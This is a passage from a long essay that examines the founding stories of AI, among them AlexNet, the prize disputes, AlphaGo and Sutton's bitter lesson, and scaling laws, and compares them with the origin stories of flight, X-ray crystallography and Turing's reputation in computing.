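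The supply of examples had grown. In the late 1980s LeCun had trained a network on 9,298 handwritten digits from American postcodes. ImageNet has 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories, which its makers took from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. Tens of thousands of people labelled the pictures through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can take on small tasks for small payments.

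The other was hardware. Graphics processors, developed for video games, carry out many simple calculations at once, and a neural network consists almost entirely of such calculations. By 2009 researchers had used these processors to train a network up to 70 times faster. Krizhevsky split AlexNet between two of them because it was too large for the memory of one. The interviewee thought this programming made the entry possible.

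### If the three authors had stayed at home

If Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had not entered, somebody else would probably have won ImageNet with a similar network within a few years, and perhaps sooner. The data, the processors and backpropagation would still have existed, as would the yearly contest that drew attention to the data. Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory had already trained similar networks on graphics processors and won smaller contests with them, including a 2011 contest for recognising traffic signs. Neural networks were also starting to overtake older methods in speech recognition.

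Werbos's experience is one argument against this confidence, because a working method went almost unused for a decade. But he had no large collection of examples and no contest whose score sceptics would have had to accept. The earlier contest wins are a stronger objection. They did not win over computer vision researchers, possibly because traffic signs looked like an easy special case. A narrower victory at ImageNet might not have won them over either. One interviewee thought that only about five laboratories in the world could get such networks to work, so there were few possible replacements.

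Without Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the change would probably have come a year or two later. That delay is too short to support people who treat 2012 as proof that a few exceptional individuals determine progress. The three had a larger effect on who benefited, since Krizhevsky and Sutskever went to Google and Hinton, their supervisor, became the public face of the field.

### How connectionists changed the aim of AI

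Cardon, Cointet and Mazières think the shift from symbolic AI to connectionism changed more than the method. They describe any "intelligent" machine as having a world (what it takes in), a calculator (what it does with that) and a target (what counts as success). The builders of symbolic AI put all three inside the program. A chess program, for example, contains the board, the rules and the definition of winning. Connectionists emptied the calculator of rules and hand-made descriptions, fed in data as raw as possible, and used labelled examples to supply the target. The machine now produced the rules that researchers used to write into it.

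The connectionists also introduced a new standard for judging research, which was success at prediction on large amounts of real data. Vision researchers had spent years designing detectors for edges and corners, and they wanted to be able to explain why each one was there. AlexNet's builders could offer little explanation of that kind, but this did not affect its score. The researchers who lost to AlexNet had not agreed that a low error rate was all there is to seeing, but they had accepted error rate as a measure for several years before they lost. Olazaran's warning that superiority cannot explain who wins a controversy is therefore weak here.

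Cardon and colleagues traced the rivalry through citations in Web of Science, a large index of scientific publications. They first identified the 100 authors cited most often in 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence", and linked those who were often cited together. A clustering algorithm divided these authors into two groups, with Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon in one and Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton in the other. The researchers then collected 106,278 publications using connectionist terms such as "perceptron" and 65,522 using symbolic terms such as "expert system", and compared how many publications from each period the two sets cited. Connectionist work led in the early days of cybernetics, symbolic work led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work has led since the mid-1990s.

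The clusters are convincing, but the timeline needs more caution. The researchers chose the search terms themselves, and they gathered the publications in 2018, when neural networks were fashionable, so the timeline may overstate connectionism's share of earlier research.

The timeline also fits poorly with the story of connectionists as persecuted believers. It puts them back in the lead in the mid-1990s, just when they are supposed to have been marginalized. This is probably because neither list of terms includes support-vector machines, to which neural networks were losing ground even as they overtook a shrinking symbolic AI. Scientists in other fields could also keep using neural networks regardless of their standing at the leading machine-learning conferences. A few specialists really were marginalized, but in a smaller area of research than they remember.

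### Two prizes

The Association for Computing Machinery gave its 2018 Turing Award to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun for conceptual and engineering breakthroughs in deep neural networks. Schmidhuber objected again in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*, pointing to Amari's training of multilayer networks and to Kunihiko Fukushima, who in 1979 published the architecture behind LeCun's postcode reader and AlexNet. In this architecture, the same small detectors scan every part of a picture.

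In October 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for "foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks" (Nobel Committee for Physics, *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2024). Hopfield's contribution was a network that stores patterns and can recover a whole one from a damaged part, and Hinton's was the Boltzmann machine, which builds on Hopfield's network. In the mailing list thread *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*, the neural network pioneer Stephen Grossberg wrote about his own part in the history, and the physicist Sara Solla reminded him that the committee had not cited Hinton for backpropagation.

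The units of a Boltzmann machine switch on and off at random, with probabilities that follow a formula from the physics of heat. To train it, researchers hold the inputs and the correct outputs fixed, let the other units settle, and strengthen the connections between units that are on together. They then release the outputs, let the units settle again, and weaken the connections between units that are on together. Once the machine behaves the same way in both phases, the changes cancel out and it gives the right outputs unaided. Olazaran calls this the connectionists' first answer to Minsky and Papert's challenge about training several layers, but the training was extremely slow. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that Boltzmann machines were "a great idea that never worked that well".

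The prize therefore honoured a piece of physics that today's systems mostly do not use, but much of the public took it as a prize for founding modern AI. Nobel rules make such confusion more likely, because at most three living people can share a science prize. Rumelhart had died in 2011. Terrence Sejnowski, who developed the Boltzmann machine with Hinton, was alive, but the committee left the third place empty. Hinton tried to correct the impression. In the University of Toronto's *In his words*, he calls the prize recognition of a large community and names Rumelhart and Sejnowski as his main mentors.

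In March 2025 Schmidhuber protested more loudly, calling the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in the online thread *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025). He said the laureates had republished methods by Amari and the Ukrainian researcher Alexey Ivakhnenko without citing them, but allowed that the original omission may have been unintentional. That is a large concession, since plagiarism ordinarily means knowing copying. Marcus's *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward* also expressed doubts about the physics prize, but it repeated the story that Hinton persisted when his approach was unpopular, and praised him for it.

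Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*, blames the myth of the lone genius and argues that progress was cumulative, with the early work of Werbos and Amari critical to Hinton's advances. The evidence on backpropagation does not support this cumulative account, because Rumelhart did not know of Werbos's work when he found the method and so cannot have built on it. Repeated independent discovery does count against the lone genius, since it shows that no particular person was indispensable, but it is not accumulation. Much of what did accumulate was data and computing power, and neither prize went to the people who supplied them.

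### One network, one brain

People who learn the history in this form will tend to see intelligence as a function that turns inputs into outputs and that a single network learns from examples, as a child's brain might. Hinton's account of thought fits this view. In a 2017 interview that Cardon and colleagues quote, he said that a thought is "just a great big vector of neural activity", meaning a long list of numbers, and that people who believed thoughts were strings of symbols had made a huge mistake.

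He did not get this view from the story of 2012. Connectionists had published much the same theory in 1986, and it helped motivate them to continue their work. Most of the researchers who came round after the contest had seen its result, which is a better reason to change one's mind than a story. If the story has influenced anyone, it is probably people who never compared the methods themselves, such as students, investors and newspaper readers.

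The comparison with a brain is loose. In the worked example, the network uses the weight of 3 twice, to carry the signal forwards and to carry the error back. Grossberg objected in 1987 that a brain would have to copy the strength of each forward connection into a separate backward one, and that no plausible physical process does this. Olazaran points out that Rumelhart and his colleagues had not claimed to model real brain activity.

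The picture of a single learner also leaves out most of the people involved. AlexNet could learn to recognise a hippopotamus because people had chosen hippopotamuses as a category and paid workers had labelled the photographs that contained them. Researchers then chose the number of layers, the connections between them and the measure of error, largely by trial and error, which one interviewee called a hacker's job. Cardon and colleagues conclude that critics should examine the data, the architecture and the objective of such systems rather than search for a programmer's hidden intentions. Later language systems need far fewer labels, but they still learn from text written by millions of people.

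## AlphaGo, the bitter lesson and intelligence as computing power

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in four of five games in Seoul. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and experts had expected to wait at least another decade for such a win. Three years after the match, the computer scientist Richard Sutton used Go as evidence for the uncomfortable lesson that researchers' cleverness matters less than the growing supply of computing power. Many people in AI now repeat this as the true story of how their field advances, although it leaves no obvious role for a founder, which is odd for a founding narrative.

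### From human games to none

The exhaustive look-ahead that had won at chess was hopeless in Go, which has far too many possible moves. From 2006 programmers instead used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations, keeps statistics on how they turn out, and spends more of the search on the moves that are doing well. Plaat's generation of researchers had learned that a program must try every move, and he says it upset their worldview that skipping moves worked much better.

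DeepMind added neural networks to this search. The researchers first trained a network to predict the moves that people had made in thousands of games. They then had it play against itself and adjusted it to favour moves that led to wins. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. They used the games from self-play to train a second network to estimate who would win from any position.

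AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, learned without any human games, and its single network began with random play. In each game, the search used the network to look ahead and found better moves than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner, which improved the next round of searching. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A more general successor, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

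Plaat calls AlphaGo a culmination of decades of research by many people. Yet he opens his book with a single day, 15 March 2016, when the match ended, and calls that day important in the history of intelligence itself.

### Move 37 and the wish to solve intelligence

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee was one that hardly any professional would have considered. Its network, trained on human games, put the probability of a person choosing the move at about one in 10,000. The blog post *Some questions after move 37* (2016), written during the match, remarked that no human observer could calculate far enough ahead to understand it. "Move 37" has since become shorthand for machine creativity.

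A 1997 chess match had already shown how little one surprising move can establish about a machine's intelligence. Garry Kasparov saw a sign of human intelligence in a strange sacrifice by IBM's Deep Blue. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, one of the machine's engineers later revealed that the move was a glitch, caused by a safeguard that made the program play something when it could not work out the best move. AlphaGo's move was not a glitch, because its search had favoured it, but spectators were again inferring a kind of mind from a move they could not explain.

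DeepMind said its mission was to "solve intelligence", which suggests that intelligence is one problem whose solution would work everywhere. Go fits this picture unusually well because every game has a winner, so DeepMind could rate each version of its program on a single scale of playing strength and show it surpassing the best humans. Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would work on other structured problems, such as protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted protein structures with great success, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out, not from scratch by playing against itself. Its success therefore gives only limited support to the idea of one solution.

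DeepMind also told its story differently from IBM. In *Deep new*, Bory (2019) compared press coverage, broadcasts and documentaries about the two matches. IBM and the media had presented Deep Blue as hardware and as an obscure, humanlike opponent in a struggle with humankind. DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as transparent, un-humanlike software that people could work with. Bory, Natale and Trudel (2021) note that publicity for the Kasparov match had used the red eye of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Artificial Intelligibility and Proxy Error* adds that an image search for Deep Blue turns up a black cabinet, while the machinery behind AlphaGo stays out of sight.

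Some of the cooperation was real. Fan Hui, the European champion who lost to AlphaGo in October 2015, spent the following months playing against it and said that his game improved. Professionals now study its moves. Minocher (2024) complains that scholars writing about AlphaGo still depict Go players as at the mercy of an algorithm. The claim of transparency is much harder to accept, because nobody watching could say why AlphaGo had played move 37.

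### Sutton's argument

DeepMind's publicity kept the computers in the background, and Sutton made them the main character. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay, claims that in 70 years of AI research the most effective methods have been general ones that exploit computing power. He gives four examples (chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision) and finds the same sequence in each:

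1. Researchers build their own knowledge of the problem into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way.
4. A breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses ever more computing for search and learning.

Sutton attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computing. Researchers plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, in which case adding knowledge is one of the only ways to improve their systems. But far more computing becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. Researchers could in principle use both knowledge and computing, but working on one leaves less time for the other, and people grow attached to the approach they have invested in.

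Sutton advises researchers to stop building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because he thinks the contents of minds are too complex for that. He argues that they should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover such things. This view equates intelligence with the process of discovery rather than with the knowledge it produces.

Kasparov, the defeated chess champion, is the only person Sutton mentions, apart from Moore and Markov, whose names appear in "Moore's law" and "hidden Markov models" (a statistical method used in speech recognition). Sutton portrays the researchers who backed human knowledge as poor losers, but names neither them nor the researchers whose methods won.

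### The human design that remained

Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of chess positions, but it evaluated them with a rating system devised by the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, so human knowledge guided the search. Sutton can fairly reply that rival chess programs also contained human knowledge, and that Deep Blue was stronger because it searched more deeply.

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) disputes DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero started from a blank slate. He treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. AlphaGo Zero's programmers supplied the tree search, the rules and the structure of the board. They also built in convolution, which scans the board with small detectors and was also used in AlexNet,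 and a procedure that exploited the board's symmetry under rotation and reflection. Most of the seventeen researchers, including Fan Hui, knew Go well.

Marcus also pointed to an earlier DeepMind system that learned Atari video games from pixels, with no built-in rules and no tree search. He suspected that DeepMind had tried it on Go and failed, though he had no evidence of that. Assuming that it could not have matched AlphaGo, he credited part of AlphaGo's strength to the built-in rules and tree search that the Atari system lacked.

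Sutton somewhat oversimplifies the history of speech recognition. He describes a DARPA-sponsored competition in the 1970s between systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract and newer statistical systems that did more computation. But Harpy, the Carnegie Mellon system that met DARPA's targets in 1976, combined such knowledge with computation. Its builders compiled knowledge of vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar into one large network, which the program searched. Statistical systems did dominate later, but for decades they still relied on pronunciation dictionaries that people had written.

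Sutton's own example of computer vision is an exception to his advice. He writes that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. But convolution assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in space, and he advises leaving such assumptions out. The networks also learned from photographs that people had labelled.

Defenders of the lesson can answer that later systems increasingly did without these human contributions. AlphaZero learned to evaluate chess positions without a grandmaster's help and dropped the procedure for rotated boards. Its successor MuZero worked without predefined rules, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Since 2020, vision researchers have built networks without convolution that match or outperform convolutional ones when given enough data. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game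 of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, report a program that learned Go with no search during training and reached roughly AlphaGo's level. The program estimates the value of each move directly, as the Atari system did. If the result holds up, Marcus was probably wrong to suspect that this family of methods could not master Go, although AlphaGo was much weaker than AlphaGo Zero.

This is a good reply, but it supports Sutton's claim about the direction of research better than his emphasis on computing power. AlphaGo used 48 of Google's specialised chips against Lee, and AlphaGo Zero needed only four. Silver and Hassabis said that the change of algorithm had made it much more powerful and efficient. The four chips were only the hardware for playing, and training on millions of games still took a lot of computing power. But Liu and Wang trained their program on seven graphics processors over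 five months, which many university laboratories could afford. Researchers' ideas repeatedly led to better ways of using computing power in Go.

The bitter lesson is also hard to refute. In the 1970s, Feigenbaum's programs, which relied on specialist knowledge, did more useful work than Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a general method that relied on search. Sutton could reply that computers were still too slow. But he does not specify how long his "long run" is, so a defender can always answer a failure by asking for more time. The words "in principle" made the Dartmouth conjecture hard to refute in a similar way.

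### The transformer, scaling laws and ChatGPT

Sutton published his essay before language models were widely known. A language model is a network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Almost all large language models today use a design called the transformer, which eight researchers, mostly at Google, introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017).

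For each word in a passage, a transformer calculates how relevant the other words are and mixes in information from them in proportion. In "the cup fell because it was wet", the transformer can draw mostly on "cup" when processing "it". Earlier translation networks read one word after another, but a transformer processes a whole passage at once during training. This suits graphics processors, so the transformer's success fits Sutton's lesson.

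"Attention Is All You Need" has become an origin story, and its title encourages this by implying that attention alone is sufficient. The work was on translation, where other researchers had already added attention to neural networks in 2014. The paper lists its eight authors in random order and states that they contributed equally, but journalists have since profiled them as the eight people who invented modern AI.

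Scaling laws come closer to a story without people. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how a model's error falls as its builders use more computing power, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). For computing power *C*, it has the form *L* = *aC*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are the fitted constants. The error *L*, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that *b* was about 0.05.

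Suppose a model has a loss of 3 and its builders multiply the computing power by ten. The loss is multiplied by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and falls to 2.67. Each further factor of ten takes off another 11 per cent:

| Computing power | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12.0% |

To halve the loss, the builders would need 2^20 times as much computing power, or about a million times. Under the law, the loss falls steadily, but each further reduction takes much more computing power than the last. In reality the curve must eventually flatten, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The formula also does not predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss.

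A company deciding whether to pay for a larger model could consult such curves, which give it a better reason to do so than an essay does. This makes it hard to credit Sutton's story with the boom. The curves also depend on the amount of training text, nearly all of it written by people, as well as on computing power. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that builders should increase the amount of text about as fast as the size of the model, and that earlier models had been trained on too little.

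The public dates the new era from 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Developers had been able to use closely related models for months. ChatGPT added a free web page where anyone could talk to the model, and further training on people's ratings of its answers. As an origin story, ChatGPT makes conversation the prime example of intelligence, as Alan Turing did in 1950 when he proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in writing. Bory, Natale and Trudel point out that Turing's test measures how people perceive a machine, not its cognitive ability, and the same caution applies to conversations with ChatGPT.

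### Sutton against his followers

Supporters of ever larger language models adopted *The Bitter Lesson* as their charter. Sonya Huang of the investment firm Sequoia Capital told Sutton in the firm's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the essay was the field's bible, and that people in her meetings constantly ask whether a project is "bitter lesson pilled". When investors use the story to decide which projects deserve money, they use it much as Malinowski's islanders used their own stories in disputes over rank.

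Sutton does not accept this use of the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel asked him whether language models follow the lesson. He answered that they use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another example of the bitter lesson. In the Sequoia podcast, he called language models both a positive and a negative example, because they scaled enormously by absorbing the internet, but the internet is finite.

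Sutton endorses McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. His deeper objection to language models is that predicting the next word is not a goal, because the prediction does not change what comes next. The models also do not learn after training, since their weights stay fixed while people use them. In an IBM profile published in Portuguese as *O homem que ensinou a IA a aprender*, he said that more computing helps but is not the core ingredient of intelligence. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he left his employer in July 2026 to start Oak Lab, which aims to build a machine that learns in real time on about 20 watts. A human brain uses roughly the same amount of power.

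Patel proposed a compromise in which a language model supplies a starting point and reinforcement learning improves it, citing the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that finding proofs is a matter of computation, whereas a machine has to learn about the physical world by acting in it. He conceded that starting with human knowledge is not necessarily harmful, but said that in practice it always had been, because people get locked into relying on it.

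AlphaGo is a counterexample to that last claim. It began with human games, improved on them through self-play and beat Lee. Nineteen months later DeepMind announced a version that did not use human games. Ten of its seventeen authors had worked on the original, so they had not been locked into their first approach. Sutton has also softened his position on combined systems. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he thinks that discovery requires generating options, testing them and keeping what works, and that purely imitative models cannot test them. But he counts AlphaGo, the mathematics system AlphaProof and the programming tool Claude Code, which runs on a language model, among the systems capable of true discovery.

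Sutton has since become the hero of a story that had none. Patel and Constantin both call him the father of reinforcement learning, and Huang told him that he had invented it. Few people seem to have noticed that one of his four examples was partly the work of his former student David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project. Sutton told Sequoia that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had made him feel vindicated, but that he had reached his view over decades of watching symbolic AI. He therefore held his view before the story existed, so the story can only have influenced other people.

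### Three other views of large models

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, rejects the idea that large models are intelligent agents in the making. It compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. A price condenses the knowledge of many buyers and sellers into one number, and a language model condenses a vast amount of writing into something people can question. On this view, asking how intelligent a model is would be a little like asking how intelligent a library is.

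This description fits a model that has only learned to imitate text well, and Sutton says much the same about such models. It fits the Olympiad results poorly, because no library contained solutions to those new problems. Models that have also learned from checked attempts at mathematics and programming can solve new problems, which print and markets cannot do. The paper's claims about how such models redistribute knowledge and power in society could still be right, because they do not depend on whether the models can solve new problems.

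In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) accept that AI may surpass people but think researchers are wrong to focus on single models. Companies announce single models, benchmarks rank them, and most safety research imagines a single powerful system. They say that scaling laws justified this focus in theory by offering a recipe for improving one model. They would prefer teams of AI agents that approach problems differently, because a varied group searches more widely and is slower to settle on a wrong answer. An example of settling too early is research on stomach ulcers, which nearly abandoned the correct bacterial explanation after early studies pointed to acid.

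Their evidence comes mostly from human science and mathematical models of groups, and AlphaGo Zero is an awkward case for them because it surpassed every human player by playing against itself. But a Go program receives the result after every game, while scientists may wait decades to learn which hypothesis was right, so variety is much more valuable in science. Some recent mathematics systems try many approaches in parallel, but they still rely on a single model, and its copies are likely to share the same blind spots.

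LeCun's technical objection to language models is that errors accumulate because the models produce an answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent for 100 pieces and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover. Patel described models that write out an approach to a mathematical problem, notice that it is wrong and start again. The long proofs and working programs that models produce are also strong evidence against these assumptions, and this part of LeCun's case is less convincing now than when he made it.

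He also argues that text contains too little about the physical world. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He wants machines to learn from video and other sensory data by predicting an abstract summary of what will happen next, rather than every pixel, and then to plan with those predictions. Success at mathematics and programming is hardly relevant to this argument, because both consist of symbols that a computer can check.

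In a 2017 debate, Marcus listed ten kinds of built-in machinery that AI systems might need, and LeCun thought none was necessary. The design LeCun published in 2022 has separate modules for perception, memory, prediction and action, among others. Most of them would learn their contents from data, but LeCun decided in advance which parts a mind needs.

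## Founding stories in other technical fields

LeCun's list of parts raises an old question about how closely a thinking machine has to resemble a mind. AI researchers often answer it with another field's founding story. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the most popular AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that people managed to fly once the Wright brothers and others stopped copying birds and turned to aerodynamics. They add that aeronautical engineering textbooks do not define the field's goal as building a machine that pigeons would mistake for another pigeon. Russell and Norvig use the story to explain why AI researchers prefer to study the principles of intelligence rather than copy the human example. By the fourth edition, in 2020, the text referred to "engineers and inventors" instead of the Wright brothers, but the story was otherwise the same.

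People outside AI also tell this story. The engineer John Lienhard, in a radio series at the University of Houston, explained that nature does such things in ways that are still too complex to copy. He conceded that people might one day learn to fly as gracefully as a bird.

### The Wright brothers and the birds

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, studied the wings of birds, especially storks, then built artificial copies and measured how much lift they produced. According to *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (2020), this took him nearly twenty years. He published the results in *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* and later built gliders that could carry a person. He died in a glider crash in 1896. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Ohio, had followed his work in the newspapers. The brothers discussed the problem of flight while Orville was recovering from typhoid, according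 to Invention & Technology's *The Wright Brothers How They Flew*.

Lilienthal had steered by shifting his weight. Some experimenters used a rudder, as on a boat. Others thought nobody could react fast enough to a gust of wind and wanted a craft that would steady itself. The Wrights wanted the pilot to have full control. Hackaday's *The Wright Flyer Engineering and Iterating* (2017) explains that they had noticed that birds turn by changing the angle of their wingtips. They designed wings that a pilot could twist.

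Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute in May 1900 that he thought buzzards regained their balance "by a torsion of the tips of the wings". Orville wrote in 1941 that the brothers had watched birds intently, but that he could not think of anything they had first learned that way. Wilbur's letter is forty years closer to the events and shows that the brothers studied birds while they were working on control. But it does not establish that the idea of twisting the wings came from birds, because Wilbur had already tried it on a kite in 1899 and may have been looking for confirmation.

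Chanute had collected the results of earlier experimenters in *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894). The Wrights adapted their gliders' braced double wing from one he and his associates had flown in 1896. He also visited their camp and wrote to them for years.

The Wrights also inherited a formula for lift, *L* = *kSV*²*C*. *S* is the area of the wing, *V* is the speed of the air, *C* depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind, and *k* is a constant for air pressure. Engineers had long taken *k* to be about 0.005, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour, and the Wrights took *C* from Lilienthal's table. For their 1901 glider, which had about 290 square feet of wing, the formula gives 0.005 × 290 × 400 × 0.5 = 290 pounds of lift at 20 miles per hour with *C* at 0.5.

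The glider produced far less lift than the Wright brothers had calculated. From its performance they worked out that *k* was about 0.0033, which reduces the 290 pounds to 191. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long with a fan at one end, and measured the lift of many small model wings. The measurements showed that Lilienthal's table was roughly right for the wing he had tested, but that the constant was wrong, as was the brothers' assumption that his figures would hold for wings of a different shape. *The Stepping Stones of Flight* is therefore largely wrong to blame Lilienthal's errors for the trouble with their first glider.

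### What survives of the flight analogy

*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) develops the analogy in more detail than the textbook does. Hayes and Ford concede that it made sense at first for people who did not know how birds stayed up to copy as much as they could, if only to find out which features mattered. In their account, progress came when engineers set goals that did not mention birds. The Wrights separated the problems of lift, control and power-to-weight ratio and solved each in turn. The resulting theory helped biologists understand real wings.

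The airfoil is the curved profile that gives a wing its lift. Lilienthal measured curved wings that he had modelled on storks', so the claim that nobody discovered the airfoil in nature goes too far. Whitby (1997), in *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, credits him with studying birds in detail but attributes working aircraft to a better understanding of aerodynamics.

The analogy with flight shows that a machine can do an animal's job by a different mechanism. It also shows that engineers can succeed at part of the job without doing all of it, since aeroplanes fly but cannot land on a branch. It does not show that inventors had to stop studying birds, because the Wrights and Lilienthal kept a few features of birds, dropped flapping and feathers, and measured the features they kept.

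Connectionists have done something similar with the brain, keeping simple units and adjustable connections and discarding most of the biology. Their success fits poorly with the textbook version of the story, because the approach that borrowed more from the brain did better than the one that borrowed less. It also fits poorly with Whitby's view that AI researchers should find an account of intelligence that refers to neither humans nor machines, as aerodynamics refers to neither birds nor aeroplanes. Researchers have built systems that do a great deal of intellectual work and still have no such account.

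Hayes and Ford used the story of flight to argue that expert systems were successes. Critics called these systems brittle, meaning that they worked only on the task their builders intended. Hayes and Ford replied that nobody would hold this against most machines, and that people held it against expert systems only because they expected AI to produce an artificial person. The story can also be used to excuse too much, because everyone can see whether an aeroplane has left the ground, while people who disagree about what intelligence is may also disagree about whether a machine has shown any.

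### A conversation in Munich

X-ray crystallographers work out how atoms are arranged in a material by passing X-rays through it. Their founding story begins early in 1912, when Paul Ewald, a doctoral student in Munich, consulted the physicist Max Laue about his thesis on how light travels through a regular lattice of atoms. Laue asked what would happen if the waves were much shorter. He reasoned that if X-rays are waves about as long as the distance between atoms, a crystal should scatter them strongly only in the few directions where the waves from all its atoms arrive in step. Senior colleagues were sceptical, partly because heat keeps atoms moving. Walter Friedrich and Paul Knipping passed X-rays through a crystal anyway and photographed a pattern of spots. The spots were strong evidence that X-rays are waves and that crystals are lattices, and Laue won the Nobel Prize in Physics for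 1914.

Ewald told the story in *Fifty Years of X-ray Diffraction* (1962), an anniversary volume for the International Union of Crystallography. In his version, Munich was special because people there still took the lattice theory of crystals seriously when most physicists neglected it.

The historian Paul Forman (1969) attacked this account in *The Discovery of the Diffraction of X-Rays by Crystals: A Critique of the Myths*. He argued from the publications of the time that physicists elsewhere had accepted lattices too, and that the story exaggerated the obstacles. He compared the story to the myths of origin that anthropologists study and thought it helped crystallographers see themselves as a community. Ewald replied in the same journal with *The Myth of Myths*, which defended his account.

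Both men had relevant evidence. A participant can remember what people in a laboratory took for granted, which journals seldom print. But Ewald was describing an event from half a century earlier in which he had played a part, and the publications of physicists outside Munich are better evidence of what they believed than his memory is.

The heroic version also tends to leave out Laue's mistake. He expected the crystal's own atoms to emit the X-rays that formed the pattern, so the experimenters chose copper sulphate, because copper emits such rays strongly. The spots actually came from the incoming beam. The experiment succeeded even though his theory was partly wrong, much as the Wrights succeeded despite using a wrong constant.

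Crystallographers still use the story to celebrate their field, and the United Nations made 2014 the International Year of Crystallography partly to mark the centenary of these discoveries. But little in the science depends on the story, so if Forman is right, crystallographers can revise their opinion of Munich without changing their idea of a crystal.

### How Turing became a founder

Alan Turing, the best-known founder of computing, was given that role in retrospect. In a 1936 paper, he described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, and he proved that a single such machine, given suitable instructions, can do the work of any other. Most of the engineers who built the first electronic computers in the 1940s did not start from this paper.

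In *Why Did Computer Science Make a Hero Out of Turing?* (2015), the historians Maarten Bullynck, Edgar Daylight and Liesbeth De Mol trace Turing's status as a hero of the field to the 1950s and 1960s, when people in computing wanted to establish a science that was more than a branch of engineering or mathematics. Turing's universal machine gave them a theory that applied to every computer, whatever its maker or parts. The Association for Computing Machinery named its highest award after him in 1966, twelve years after his death.

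The choice was retrospective but not arbitrary, because Turing had designed an actual computer in 1945 and his theorem explains why one machine can run any program. The story is misleading mainly when people conclude that the theory produced the machines.

AI researchers took up a different paper, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), published in the philosophy journal *Mind*. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a party game. A judge exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is the woman. Then a machine takes the man's place. According to *The Trouble with the Turing Test* in The New Atlantis, Turing reasoned that if the judge can distinguish computers from people no better than men from women, we have no good reason to deny that the computer was thinking.

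Hayes and Ford read Turing's rules literally, so they think the judge is still looking for the woman and does not suspect that a machine is playing. Most readers think the judge's task is to tell a machine from a person. Hayes and Ford also suggest that Turing, whom the British authorities prosecuted for homosexuality, may have chosen gender as the subject to make people think about what it means to be human. Their suggestion about his motive is speculation, but their reading of the rules is at least as close to the text as the usual one.

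### From a game to a test

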